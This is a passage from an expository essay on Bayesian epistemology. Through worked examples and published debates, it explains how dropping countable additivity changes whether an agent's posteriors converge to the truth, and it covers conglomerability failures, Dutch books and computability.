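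After n green days, the agent has ruled out a change on any of those days. The remaining hypotheses all predicted what it saw with certainty, so Bayes' rule only rescales them. The posterior of "never changes" is

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/(2(n + 1))) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

which tends to 1. Now suppose a second agent also gives probability 1/2 to "never changes" and 1/2 to a change on some day, but spreads the second half over the days as in de Finetti's lottery. Every particular day has probability 0. After n green days, this agent has ruled out n possibilities with a total probability of 0. A later change still has prior probability 1/2, and the posterior of "never changes" is

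(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2

It remains at 1/2 for as long as the light stays green.

| Green days so far | Prior probability of a later change, first agent | Posterior of "never", first agent | Prior probability of a later change, second agent | Posterior of "never", second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.917 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
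| 100 | 0.005 | 0.990 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both agents use Bayes' rule correctly. Both also calculate the probability of a later change by subtracting the probability of a change by day n from 1/2, which requires only finite additivity. Countable additivity matters only for the limit of that remainder as n grows. The events "changes after day n" shrink, and no day of change belongs to all of them, so their probabilities must tend to 0 under countable additivity but can stay constant without it.

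A green day is not evidence for "never changes" over any particular rival that the agent hasn't yet ruled out. For the first agent, the odds between "never" and "changes on day 1,000" start at about a million to one and stay there until day 1,000. The posterior of "never" rises only because the agent eliminates other rivals, one each day. The second agent's prior gives each rival probability zero, so eliminating them one at a time doesn't raise the posterior of "never".

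Pomatto and Sandroni (2017), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Inductive Inference*, note that the axiom is used at the same point in a similar example. The conclusion holds for any countably additive prior that gives "never changes" a positive probability, however the agent spreads the rest over the days. But the theorem doesn't limit how long convergence takes. If the prior probability of a change after day n were 1/(2 log₂(n + 2)), the posterior probability of "never changes" would still tend to 1, but it would take about 2⁹⁹ green days to reach 0.99. Even with one observation per second instead of one per day, that would take more than a trillion times the age of the universe.

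An agent could also take an intermediate position by dividing its probability of a change equally, with half of it spread over the days in the ordinary way and half as in the lottery. Endless green days would eliminate the ordinary part but leave the lottery part intact, so the posterior of "never" would rise from 1/2 towards a limit of 2/3.

### New inseparable pairs

Giving up countable additivity also changes which hypotheses are inseparable. Treat "changes on some day" as a single hypothesis. In the first agent's prior it gives n green days a likelihood of 1/(n + 1), whereas "never changes" gives them a likelihood of 1, so the evidence separates the two. In the second agent's prior both hypotheses give n green days a likelihood of 1. Both also give likelihood 0 to every finite record that contains a red day. By the definition of inseparability they are now inseparable, though they flatly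 contradict each other about the infinite run. (If the light does turn red, the second agent faces the separate problem of updating on an event to which it gave probability 0.)

This can't happen with two countably additive probability functions. If they agree on every finite record, they agree on the probability of every event that the infinite run determines. The events "green for the first n days" shrink towards "always green" as n grows, so by countable additivity their probabilities converge to the probability of "always green". The two functions agree on each of those probabilities, so they also agree on the limit. A standard uniqueness theorem in measure theory covers more complicated events.

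Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, construct a pair of priors that shows how far apart merely finitely additive and countably additive agents can be while agreeing on all finite records. Translated to the indicator light, which may now turn green again after a red day, the countably additive prior is as follows:

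- with probability 1/2, the light is always green;
- with probability 1/4, a fair coin decides its colour each day;
- with probability 1/4, it is red on exactly one day, which is day k with probability 1/2ᵏ.

The other prior replaces "always green" with "red on exactly one day, chosen by a lottery in which each day has probability 0". Any finite record has the same probability under both priors, because the lottery's red day falls after the record ends with probability 1. But the probability of "exactly one red day, ever" is 1/4 under the countably additive prior and 3/4 under the other prior.

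Suppose agents with these priors see ten green days. The countably additive agent is 99.9 per cent sure that the light will never turn red. The other is 99.95 per cent sure that it will be red on exactly one day. More green days make each agent surer of its own view. Yet they make identical forecasts for tomorrow, next year and any other finite stretch.

Khan and colleagues prove that the posteriors of this merely finitely additive prior converge to the truth with probability 1 for every hypothesis that the infinite run settles. Such convergence is therefore not unique to countably additive priors. It also does not guarantee that an agent will reach the truth. Each of the two agents assigns probability 1 to reaching the truth about whether the light will ever turn red, but if the light stays green forever, they will approach certainty in opposite answers.

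Pomatto and Sandroni give an even more extreme example, in which one agent is certain that the sequence follows some law and the other is certain that it does not. An infinite sequence can count as following a law if a computer program could generate it. Pomatto and Sandroni start with a countably additive probability function that gives these sequences a total probability of 1. They then construct a finitely additive one that assigns the same probability to every finite record but gives these sequences a total probability of 0.

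### How an agent can fail on a simple hypothesis

Juhl and Kelly (1994), in *Realism, Convergence, and Additivity*, used convergence to make a sceptical argument against the claim that science finds the truth. They pointed to a coherent agent considering a simple universal hypothesis, of the form "every observation is like this". The agent never gives the hypothesis probability 0 before a counterexample appears, but it still fails to find the truth about it on an uncountable set of possible sequences. The trivial method of believing the hypothesis until a counterexample appears does better, because it ends up with the right answer on every sequence.

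The indicator light example can be extended to include an agent of this kind. Suppose there is also a lamp, which is on or off each day. The agent keeps the first agent's prior for the day of change. It also believes that the lamp is on two days in three if the indicator will never turn red, and one day in three if it will. In fact, the indicator stays green forever and the lamp is on one day in three. After 30 days, with the lamp on for 10 of them, the lamp observations have multiplied the odds in favour of a coming change by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the green days have divided them by 31. The agent now thinks a change is about 33 times as likely as no change. Its posterior for the true hypothesis, "never changes", tends to 0.

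The agent gives such sequences a total probability of 0 because it is certain that, if the indicator never changes, the lamp will be on two days in three. According to Juhl and Kelly, this result depends on countable additivity. In the lamp example, a prior that is only finitely additive can match the agent's on every finite record and on "never changes", yet give the failure set a probability of 1/2. An agent with this prior would be certain that, if the indicator never changed, it would fail to realise this. In a passage quoted by Khan and colleagues, Juhl and Kelly called countable additivity "a powerful axiom for scientific realism" and wanted philosophers to scrutinise it as one.

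Belot objects that the countably additive agent is too sure of itself, which bears on whether rational agents must obey countable additivity. The mathematics doesn't settle that question, but it shows that the agent's confidence doesn't follow from Bayes' rule alone.

### Is there a law, and which law is it?

Pomatto and Sandroni ask how much confidence in learning remains without the axiom of countable additivity. They consider an agent that observes an infinite sequence of zeros and ones. The agent regards a countable set of sequences as following laws, gives each of them a positive prior probability, and also allows that the observed sequence may follow no law. They distinguish two doubts that might remain after any amount of regular data. In the first, which they name after David Hume, the agent doubts that there is a law. In the second, it accepts that there is a law but doubts that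 it can identify which one. They name this doubt after Nelson Goodman, a philosopher known for a puzzle about late changes.

Countable additivity rules out both doubts. An agent whose probabilities aren't countably additive can have either doubt without the other. The second agent watching the light has Goodman's doubt, because "always green" and "green until day n, then red" are all laws and the agent can't settle on one. To produce Hume's doubt, Pomatto and Sandroni give half the prior weight to a countably additive function that is certain of a law and half to the matching function that is certain there is none. The probability that the data follow a law then stays at 1/2 whatever the agent sees. By changing the weights, they can keep that probability below any positive number they choose.

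Pomatto and Sandroni's main theorem is that an agent is free of both doubts if and only if its prior is countably additive on the events that can be built from finite records and individual laws. An agent whose prior breaks this rule therefore has at least one of the doubts, but it need not be a thorough sceptic. Pomatto and Sandroni also construct a prior that breaks the rule and is still certain that data will reveal whether there is a law, even when there is none. They report that priors of this kind still exist when laws may involve chance, as do priors with only one of the two doubts, but that extending the main theorem to such laws is a very difficult problem.

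Short-range prediction does not require countable additivity. If the sequence follows a law that the agent gave positive probability, the agent eventually becomes almost certain that the law will hold for the next thousand observations, or any other fixed number. Each time the light is green, the probability of the record so far is multiplied by the probability the agent had given to green that day. If "always green" has prior probability 1/2, this product can never fall below 1/2. The agent can therefore give red a probability of 10 per cent or more on at most six of the green days, since 0.9⁷ is less than 1/2.

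This argument uses only finite additivity and Bayes' rule, so it also applies to the agent whose posterior for "never changes" is stuck at 1/2. On each green day, that agent is certain that the light will stay green for the next thousand days and doubts only whether it will stay green forever. Pomatto and Sandroni connect this result to de Finetti, who thought that conditional probability had dissolved the problem of induction. He seems to have been right for anyone whose decisions depend only on the next thousand days. But if a decision depends on whether the light will *ever* turn red, the agent's doubt matters as much on day one million as on day one.

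### Nielsen's characterization and its refutation

Some, but not all, merely finitely additive agents can expect to learn the truth. Nielsen tried to identify exactly which ones can in a dissertation chapter that he published as an article in 2021. He distinguishes three senses in which posteriors can converge to the truth.

- They converge *in probability* if, for any tolerance, the chance that the posterior on day n misses the truth by more than that tolerance tends to 0 as n grows.
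- They converge *almost surely* if, with probability 1, the posterior tends to the truth.
- They converge *almost uniformly* if the agent can set aside a group of sequences with as small a total probability as it likes, and on all the others the posterior comes within any given tolerance of the truth by a common deadline.

With countable additivity, almost sure and almost uniform convergence are equivalent by Egorov's theorem, and both imply convergence in probability. Without countable additivity, almost uniform convergence still implies the other two, but almost sure convergence implies neither. Nielsen shows this with de Finetti's lottery. Someone who counts upwards from 1 is certain to reach the winning number eventually, but at every point in the count the probability of having reached it is 0.

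His first theorem is that posteriors converge in probability if and only if the prior has what he calls the approximation property. A prior has this property if, for every hypothesis and every margin of error, there is a question that a finite record settles and whose answer differs from the truth of the hypothesis with probability smaller than that margin. The second agent's prior for the light lacks this property. A finite record is the same whether the light never changes or changes after the record ends, so any rule that uses the record to guess whether the light will ever change must give the same answer in both cases. Each case has probability 1/2, so the rule is wrong with probability 1/2 no matter how long the record is.

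For almost uniform convergence, Nielsen added a limited form of countable additivity, which he calls countable additivity on conditional hitting times. It requires the probability that a hypothesis's posterior ever exceeds a given threshold to equal the sum of the probabilities that it first does so on day 1, day 2, and so on. According to his second theorem, posteriors converge almost uniformly if and only if the prior has both properties.

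His argument that the two properties suffice adapts a standard proof. By the approximation property, for any small probability ε and tolerance δ, some finite record settles a question that disagrees with the hypothesis (a "mismatch") with probability less than εδ/2. Once the record has settled the question, the posterior of the hypothesis is within δ of the right answer unless there is a mismatch or the posterior probability of a mismatch exceeds δ. Whenever that posterior exceeds δ, a mismatch does have a probability of at least δ. So, by the condition on hitting times, the chance that the posterior ever exceeds δ is less than ε/2. The sequences where either exception occurs therefore have a total probability of less than ε.

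Khan and colleagues accept each of these steps but show that the conclusion does not follow. The set-aside sequences depend on the tolerance δ, whereas almost uniform convergence requires a single group that works for every tolerance. With countable additivity, one can build such a group by combining groups with probabilities of at most ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on for ever finer tolerances, because together they have a probability of at most ε. Without countable additivity, infinitely many groups of tiny probability can together have a probability of 1, as the numbers in de Finetti's lottery do. The same gap is visible in the dissertation's version of the proof.

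A gap in a proof does not make a theorem false, so Khan and colleagues also built a counterexample. Translated to the light, it puts part of the prior's weight on "red on exactly one day", with the day chosen by a lottery. The rest goes to an ordinary countably additive prior, in which the first red day is day k with probability 1/2ᵏ. After that day, either the light stays green for ever or a fair coin decides its colour each day. The coin option has probability 1/2 if k is odd, 1/3 if k is divisible by 2 but not by 4, 1/4 if k is divisible by 4 but not by 8, and so on.

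Suppose the light turns red on day k and never again. On that day, the agent's posterior for "there will be more red days" equals the probability of the coin option, which depends on k and might be 1/2 or 1/3. Since there will be no more red days, this posterior is also the agent's error. The error then falls to 0 as green days accumulate.

Khan and colleagues choose a lottery that gives probability 0 to the odd days, to the days divisible by 2 but not by 4, and to each later group formed in the same way. For a tolerance of 1 per cent, only the first 98 groups have errors that are too large. Their total probability is 0, so the agent can set them aside, and the same holds for any other fixed tolerance. To satisfy every tolerance at once, the agent would have to keep only finitely many days from each group, because all the days in a group have the same error. But the lottery also gives probability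 0 to any such collection of days, so the agent would have to set aside the lottery's entire share of the prior, which is not small.

The counterexample has both of Nielsen's properties, but its posteriors converge almost surely and not almost uniformly, so his second theorem is false as stated. The theorem still holds in one direction, because any prior whose posteriors converge almost uniformly must have both properties. The counterexample does not affect his first theorem, which is about convergence in probability.

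Some of his other claims are true even though their published proofs failed. Khan and colleagues give a new proof that uncountably many merely finitely additive priors converge to the truth almost uniformly. Making the coin option's probabilities tend to 0 as k grows, for example by setting them to 1/(k + 1), is enough to produce such a prior. They also reprove that a prior can have the approximation property without meeting the condition on hitting times. It is again an open question whether a prior can meet the condition on hitting times without having the approximation property.

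Nielsen also concluded that his two properties guarantee almost sure convergence. The counterexample does not refute this claim, since its posteriors do converge almost surely, and Khan and colleagues prove the claim for the family of priors that includes the counterexample. Whether the claim holds in general is still open, as is exactly what a prior needs for almost sure convergence. Repairing the theorem about almost uniform convergence would require a stronger condition that controls the hitting times for all thresholds together, and nobody has yet formulated a minimal one.

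## Whether rational credences must be countably additive

An agent whose credences (degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities) are countably additive is certain that it will reach the truth about any hypothesis that an endless record of evidence would settle. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can reasonably doubt that it will, and so about whether rational credences must be countably additive.

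### Belot's charge

Belot argues that such certainty is arrogant. Suppose the indicator light can now change colour any number of times, and an agent wonders whether it will eventually settle on one colour. The agent gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that a fair coin decides the colour every day, in which case the light is practically certain never to settle. It gives the other 1/2 to "settles", the hypothesis that a fair coin decides the colour for the first k days and one last flip then fixes it permanently. Under "settles", k is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8, and so on.

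If the light is green for 10 days, red for 20, green for 40, red for 80, and so on, it never settles, and the agent's posterior for "settles" never converges. The posterior reaches 99.7 per cent at the end of every run and falls below 0.1 per cent the next day.

Belot calls a prior open-minded about a hypothesis if, after any record, some continuation would bring the hypothesis's probability to at least one half and another would bring it below one half. He proves that for every open-minded prior, some sequence will make this probability switch back and forth forever, and that such sequences are, in one mathematical sense, typical.

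That sense comes from topology, the study of closeness and limits, and can be explained with a game. Two players take turns extending an endless sequence, each adding as many days as she likes. A set of sequences is *typical* if the second player can always force the finished sequence into it, and *meagre* if she can always keep the sequence out of it. The failure set of an open-minded prior is typical because, on each turn, the second player can add a run of one colour long enough to raise the probability of "settles" above one half, then vary the colours until it falls back below one half. The agent therefore changes its mind infinitely often, whatever the first player does.

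The agent nevertheless gives its failure set probability 0, as the convergence theorem requires. Belot imagines someone choosing a prior for such a problem. She might like one prior best and still suspect that it will fail, but a Bayesian can't do both, because adopting the prior means being certain that it will succeed. Adjusting the prior won't help her much. If it fails on only countably many sequences, she can change it to succeed on all of those, but it will then fail on infinitely many others where it succeeded before.

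Belot argues that a Bayesian can't dismiss the sequences in the failure set as sceptical fantasies like Descartes's demon, because observation eventually rules out every false sequence in this problem. Someone who wonders whether a possibly chaotic physical system is really periodic also seems right to think that later data could overturn any verdict based on a finite record. This counts against another Bayesian reply, which is to ban open-minded priors.

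The ban wouldn't be enough anyway. Every Bayesian who forecasts the probability of snow each day is certain that, in the long run, the average of her forecasts above one half will match the frequency of snow on those days, and likewise for her forecasts below one half. On a typical sequence this doesn't happen, because the second player in the game can make it snow exactly when the forecast is below one half, and can do so for long enough on each turn to keep the averages from matching the frequencies.

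### Replies that keep the axiom

Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, first argues that no prior can be open-minded about every set of sequences, because there are uncountably many sequences and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many of them. Closed-mindedness can also be sensible. Suppose an agent is sure that independent tosses of one coin decide the light's colour, and gives positive probability to every rational bias and none to irrational ones. Once a finite record includes both colours, the agent's probability that the light will settle is 0 and will stay 0 whatever it sees next, yet there seems to be nothing wrong with the prior.

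He also denies that topology should govern belief. Topology deals with closeness and limits, while probability theory deals with rational degrees of belief, so he sees no reason why a topologically typical set should have positive probability. Belot's argument seems to have a serious gap here. The game shows that an adversary could fool the agent, but most agents have no reason to think an adversary is choosing their data.

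Huttegger's positive proposal starts from the fact that agents only ever have finite records. Over any finite number of days, each sequence on which the agent fails matches one on which it succeeds. Following the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, he suggests dropping infinite sequences as basic objects and treating two events as the same if they differ only by an event of probability 0. The event that the agent fails is then the same as the impossible event, and convergence holds without exceptions.

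Huttegger defends this step by arguing that finite observation can't draw the distinctions it removes. But finite observation can't conclusively separate "settles" from "never settles" either, and his approach keeps those distinct if the prior gives both positive probability. The failure set is eliminated because the agent's own prior gave it probability 0, which is what Belot complained about.

His emphasis on finite records does show how limited the required certainty is. The certainty that bothers Belot is only about the endless run, and a Bayesian agent need not be certain of having reached the truth by any particular day. Weatherson (2015) gives a small example in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*. An agent sees the first of three binary digits and must judge whether the three contain more 1s than 0s. If all eight sequences are equally likely, the agent beforehand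 assigns a probability of only 3/4 to its credence landing on the right side of one half.

Weatherson nonetheless thinks Belot's argument succeeds against agents with a single countably additive prior. He proposes representing an agent by a set of priors, each updated by Bayes' rule. He compares the set to a parliament, whose members may reasonably claim together the power to make law, though no member should claim it alone. Likewise, each prior can be certain of its own success without the agent being certain of success. He counts the agent as successful only if all its priors reach the right side of one half by a common deadline and stay there.

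This can fail. Suppose every prior in the set gives half its weight to a fair coin and divides the other half among repeating patterns. Every pattern gets positive probability, but different priors divide that half differently. If the light stays green for ever, each prior eventually favours a repeating pattern. But after 30 days the fair coin gives the record a probability of about one in a billion, and any prior whose repeating patterns together give the record a lower probability still favours the coin. The set contains such a prior however long the record gets, so the agent as a whole never becomes confident that the pattern repeats.

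Weatherson recognizes that this agent is too cautious, since no evidence could make it confident of a repeating pattern. He therefore wants a stronger condition, which requires that for each rival answer, some possible evidence would make the agent confident of it. His proposal also leaves the agent with a set of probabilities, when a decision may require a single probability.

### Elga's humble agent

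According to *Bayesian humility* (Elga, 2015), Belot's argument has no force against Bayesians who don't require countable additivity. They can allow an agent to doubt that it will reach the truth, or even to be certain that it won't.

His example concerns the hypothesis H that a coin's long-run frequency of heads is 0.9. A *rising coin* has a 0.1 chance of heads up to some toss and a 0.9 chance afterwards, and de Finetti's lottery picks the toss at which the chance changes. The change comes after any given toss with probability 1, so every finite record has the same probability as it would from a coin with a constant 0.1 chance of heads, even though the long-run frequency is 0.9. A *falling coin* starts with a 0.9 chance and changes to 0.1, so its finite records match those of a coin with a constant 0.9 chance, while its long-run frequency is 0.1. The agent gives each coin probability 1/2.

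Suppose the agent sees eight heads and two tails. These results are 9⁶, or 531,441, times as probable for the falling coin as for the rising one, so the probability of H drops to about two in a million. If H is true, nine tosses in ten are heads in the complete sequence, so as the record grows, the agent becomes increasingly sure that the coin is the falling one and that H is false. If H is false, the agent becomes sure that H is true. The agent therefore gives probability 1 to ending up certain of a falsehood.

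Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, dispute that this agent is humble. At every toss it is certain that the change still lies ahead, so it is practically certain that its current verdict on H is right. It can go wrong only by observing tosses beyond the change, which has probability 0 at each stage. In Nielsen's terms, its posteriors converge to the truth in probability, though with probability 1 they tend to the wrong answer along the complete sequence. The agent is therefore humble only in a strange sense, since it is almost certain of its current verdict while being sure that verdicts like it are wrong in the end.

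Cisewski and colleagues give a clearer example of failure. Both coins are fair until the change, after which one lands heads nine times in ten and the other one time in ten. Any finite record of tosses is equally probable under either coin, so the posterior probability of each stays at 1/2 forever. This agent does expect never to learn which coin it is. Cisewski and colleagues agree that finite additivity makes such priors possible, but deny that this makes the priors reasonable.

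### Permission, obligation and consensus

Cisewski and colleagues also attack the topological standard. They take Belot to hold that nobody should give probability 1 to a meagre set, and, more strongly, that everybody should give probability 0 to any hypothesis that picks out a meagre set. The sequences in which the frequency of heads tends to a limit form a meagre set, because in the game the second player can prevent a limit by adding a huge number of heads and then a far larger number of tails. A fair coin's frequency tends to 1/2 with probability 1, so the weaker rule would forbid anyone to believe that a coin is fair.

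The stronger rule would make every agent certain, whatever the evidence, that the frequency of heads will forever swing between values arbitrarily close to 0 and values arbitrarily close to 1. Cisewski and colleagues conclude that a standard meant to encourage modesty would impose on everyone an extreme opinion about the long run.

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, reply that Belot needs only a much weaker premise, that an agent may sometimes give positive probability to a typical failure set. He objects to Bayesianism for *forbidding* modesty, and one can say that modesty should sometimes be permissible without saying that it is compulsory. They compare this with de Finetti's view that a rational agent may regard an infinite lottery as fair, which doesn't imply that everyone must regard every infinite lottery as fair.

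Elga's approach already meets that demand, and Nielsen and Stewart extend it to all of an agent's typical failure sets at once. They start with a two-valued probability function U, which gives every event either 0 or 1 and gives 1 to every typical set. Mathematicians can prove that such functions exist using the axiom of choice, although the proof doesn't construct one. An agent can then mix U with any countably additive prior P:

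M(A) = y × P(A) + (1 − y) × U(A)

where y is between 0 and 1. If y is 0.9, every typical set has probability at least 0.1 under M. In particular, the agent gives a probability of at least 0.1 to failing whenever its failure set is typical.

Nielsen and Stewart also prove that any assignment of probabilities to finite records can be extended to a finitely additive function that gives every typical set probability 1. An agent can therefore assign every finite record the same probability as someone who believes the coin is fair, and still be certain that the frequency of heads has no limit. They present these results as an answer to Belot on his own terms. They sympathize with the view that topology has nothing to do with rational confidence, and say that a convincing version of his argument would have to explain when the two should agree.

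Cisewski and colleagues propose a different standard of modesty. Inspired by the philosopher C. S. Peirce, they hold that investigators should be able to settle their disputes by sharing observations. They would judge a prior's modesty by how many hypotheses, rival opinions and possible records allow updating to produce agreement on the truth. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem guarantees agreement for countably additive agents who give probability 0 to the same events. An agent who expects to stay at 1/2 about the two coins fails this standard because it will neither become certain nor come to agree with countably additive colleagues, who will agree among themselves.

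This standard supports countable additivity when an endless record would settle the question, but it can't be a general test of rationality. Two countably additive agents who hear the tosses over the telephone may disagree forever about whether the coin is a nickel or a dime, without either being dogmatic.

### Certainty that feels the same when it is false

In *Deceptive Credences*, Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021) argue that the doubt in Nielsen and Stewart's mixture is not modesty. They call an infinite sequence *deceptive* for a hypothesis if the agent's posterior tends to 1 although the hypothesis is false, or to 0 although it is true. They regard this as the worst way to fail, worse than endlessly changing one's mind or remaining undecided, because nothing in the agent's experience shows that the certainty is mistaken.

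As an example, the mixture can have y = 0.9, with P as the fair coin and H now the hypothesis that the frequency of heads swings forever between values near 0 and values near 1. The fair coin gives H probability 0 and U gives it probability 1, so the mixture gives H a prior of 0.1. U gives every event probability 0 or 1, so under U the outcome of every toss is certain. These outcomes form a single infinite sequence, but U gives that complete sequence probability 0.

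If the first ten tosses match U's predictions, the agent's probability for H rises to 99.1 per cent. At the first mismatch, U's share of the mixture drops to 0, leaving only the fair coin, and the agent is certain from then on that H is false. But under U, H is true and the tosses are sure to depart from the predicted sequence eventually, even though the probability of a departure by any given toss is 0. So the agent initially assigns probability 0.1 to becoming certain that H is false when H is true.

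Gong and colleagues then ask what difference this 0.1 makes. Suppose the agent faces a series of decisions that each depend on the probability of H. Once its posterior for H is 0, it decides as if it had never considered the possibility of deception, so its initial doubt no longer has any effect. It can't treat deceptive certainty differently from accurate certainty, because its current probabilities already take account of all its evidence.

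That is a strong objection to calling the mixture modest, but it applies only to decisions that depend on H and come after the agent has become certain. Before the first toss, the agent could consider whether to let its future self act alone or to bind itself to a fixed rule. A 0.1 probability of being deceived could well matter to that decision. Unless the commitment is binding, however, the agent will want to abandon it as soon as it becomes certain.

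Not all merely finitely additive agents are deceived in this way, either. The agent whose posterior stays at 1/2 about the two changing coins never becomes certain, so its doubt affects every decision that depends on the answer. Gong and colleagues themselves construct a prior under which the probability of H stays at, say, 0.1 whatever the record. They also say they don't know whether their result about the mixture extends to every prior from Nielsen and Stewart's other construction. They object to those priors mainly because an agent that begins certain of H can learn nothing about it.

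Countably additive agents can also be misled, as the agent watching the indicator light was by the lamp, but they give that outcome probability 0. Dropping countable additivity lets an agent acknowledge the danger, but in these examples the agent's doubt either disappears just when the agent goes wrong or never changes with the evidence.

### Posteriors that can move in only one direction

Dropping the axiom also causes a more practical problem, which can arise without an infinite record. For example, a sealed envelope contains a whole number, and a fair coin decided how to choose it. If the coin landed heads, the number is n with probability 1/2ⁿ. If it landed tails, the number came from de Finetti's lottery, in which every number has probability 0.

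The agent opens the envelope and finds a 7. This had probability 1/128 given heads and 0 given tails, so the posterior probability of heads is 1. Any other number would also have led to a posterior of 1. Before opening the envelope, the agent gives heads a probability of 1/2, yet it knows that it will become certain of heads whatever number it finds, even if the coin landed tails.

This is a failure of *conglomerability*. A probability function is conglomerable for a list of mutually exclusive possibilities, one of which must be true, if the probability of every hypothesis lies within the range of its probabilities conditional on the items. Here, heads has probability 1 conditional on each number, but its unconditional probability is 1/2. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in 1984 that, under fairly mild conditions, every merely finitely additive probability function fails to be conglomerable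 for some countable list.

The agent need not end up certain. Suppose that after tails, a second fair coin decides between the lottery and the ordinary method used after heads. Each number is then twice as probable given heads as given tails.

| Number found | Probability given heads | Probability given tails | Posterior of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 2/3 |
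| 7 | 1/128 | 1/256 | 2/3 |
| n | 1/2ⁿ | 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ | 2/3 |

Under countable additivity, the prior of heads would equal the average of its possible posteriors, weighted by the probability of each observation. Here the probabilities of the individual numbers add up to only 3/4, although the envelope is certain to contain a number. The weighted sum of the posteriors is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, which equals the prior, but the remaining 1/4 of the probability is not assigned to any number the agent could find.

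Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld called this "reasoning to a foregone conclusion" in a 1996 article of that name. An experimenter who wants to raise the probability of heads is sure to succeed by opening the envelope. A countably additive agent can't design an experiment like that. If the agent starts at even odds and the hypothesis is false, the chance that its odds will ever reach 19 to 1 in favour of the hypothesis is at most 1 in 19, even if the experimenter can stop whenever the data look good.

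The agent can also lose money. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Before opening the envelope, the agent values the ticket at 50p and will gladly buy it for 45p. Afterwards, whatever number the envelope contains, it values the ticket at about 33p and will gladly sell it back for 40p, so it is certain to lose 5p. If it foresees this once it holds the ticket, it should be willing to pay up to 10p to keep the envelope sealed, because opening it would lead the agent to sell for 40p a ticket it now values at 50p. Kadane and colleagues also discuss this consequence, that a Bayesian might pay to avoid free information.

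De Finetti discovered failures of conglomerability around 1930 and accepted them as a consequence of finite additivity. Colin Howson, who defended de Finetti's position in 2014, blamed such paradoxes on conditionalization (updating by Bayes' rule). If the agent can foresee that following this rule will raise its credence from 1/2 to 2/3 whatever happens, perhaps it shouldn't follow the rule.

That reply is consistent. But every possible observation in this example has positive probability, so Bayes' rule gives a definite answer each time. An agent that rejects the answer needs another way to update, and needs to know when to use it. For an agent that keeps using Bayes' rule, the envelope example seems to be a better reason to accept countable additivity than anything in the dispute about typical sets.

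### Infinitely many bets

Another argument for countable additivity uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose the agent thinks de Finetti's lottery is fair. For each number n, someone asks to buy a ticket that pays £1 if n wins. The agent thinks each ticket is worthless, so it sells the first for 25p, the second for 12.5p, the third for 6.25p, and so on. Together the tickets bring in 50p. One number must win, so the agent pays out £1 and is certain to lose 50p.

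This book requires infinitely many sales, and the agent expects to profit from any finite number of them. After a thousand sales it has very nearly 50p and gives probability 0 to having to pay. De Finetti's standard of coherence forbids only sure losses from finitely many bets, so an agent can meet it while refusing the full infinite set of bets. Howson defended de Finetti on this point too, denying that coherence requires countable additivity. The envelope avoids part of this difficulty because the agent loses after only two trades, though it must be disposed to make the second trade for each of infinitely many numbers.

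Arguments from infinite sets of bets may also prove too much. Suppose a spinner is equally likely to stop at any point on a circle. Each exact point has probability 0, so an agent might give away, for every point, a ticket that pays £1 if the spinner stops there. The agent is then certain to lose £1. If this showed that the agent was irrational, probabilities would have to be additive over uncountable collections too, and we would have to give up every smooth distribution, including the normal distributions used for the woman's weight and the error of her scales.

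Kenny Easwaran argued in *Why Countable Additivity?* (2013) that some arguments for the axiom do not extend to uncountably many possibilities. In the lottery example, the agent sold each ticket for a positive price, and the prices added up to only 50p. Positive prices for uncountably many tickets always add up to an infinite sum, so the same method fails against the believer in the spinner. The envelope argument doesn't extend either, because at most countably many mutually exclusive observations can have positive probability.

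De Finetti objected that countable additivity demands too much of the agent. If the probabilities of the tickets must add up to 1, some finite collection of tickets must have 99 per cent of the total probability, so the agent has to favour some tickets over others even if it knows no difference between them. Similarly, the agent that spread its credence over the days in the ordinary way was 99 per cent sure that the light would change by day 99, if it changed at all. An agent could reasonably choose a later day, but countable additivity requires that there be some day by which it is 99 per cent sure the light will have changed, if it changes at all.

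One can reply that nobody has described a physical process that would give every whole number an equal chance of being picked, so believing in such a lottery may be unreasonable. Nielsen and Stewart mention this reply without endorsing it. The reply works better against lotteries than against an agent that has no idea when a change might come. That agent isn't claiming that some process makes all days equally likely, and it may object to having to choose a deadline without evidence.

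### Whether a machine could have such credences

If the agent is a computer program, we can also ask whether it could calculate merely finitely additive probabilities. Call a question about the day of the change *decidable* if a program can determine, for any given day, whether a change on that day would make the answer yes. For example, "Will the light change on a prime-numbered day?" is decidable. A probability function over the days is *computable* if a single program can take any decidable question and return the probability of a yes answer to any requested accuracy.

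Countably additive functions can be computable. With the ordinary prior for the light, the probability of a change after day n is 1/(2(n + 1)), which is 0.001 when n is 499. So the program can find the probability of a change on a prime-numbered day to within 0.001 by adding up the probabilities for the prime-numbered days up to day 499.

No merely finitely additive function over the days is computable in this sense. Suppose a program called Estimator could calculate the probabilities in de Finetti's lottery. A programmer could then define a set of days with a second program that runs Estimator on the second program's own code. The second program includes every day in the set until Estimator returns an estimate. If the estimate is above one half, the program includes no further days, so the set is finite and its true probability is 0. If the estimate is one half or less, the program continues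 to include every day, so the true probability is 1. The estimate is off by at least one half in both cases, and Estimator also fails if it never returns an estimate. The same construction works for other merely finitely additive functions if the set starts on a late enough day and the threshold for the estimate is changed.

The result still allows a program to have some merely finitely additive credences. It could give probability 0 to any finite list of days, 1 to all the days outside such a list, and 1/7 to every seventh day. The agent whose posterior for "never changes" stayed at 1/2 needed only these credences. But a program can't extend them to every question it could otherwise represent. Countable additivity doesn't guarantee computability either, since a countably additive prior can give each day a weight that no program can calculate.

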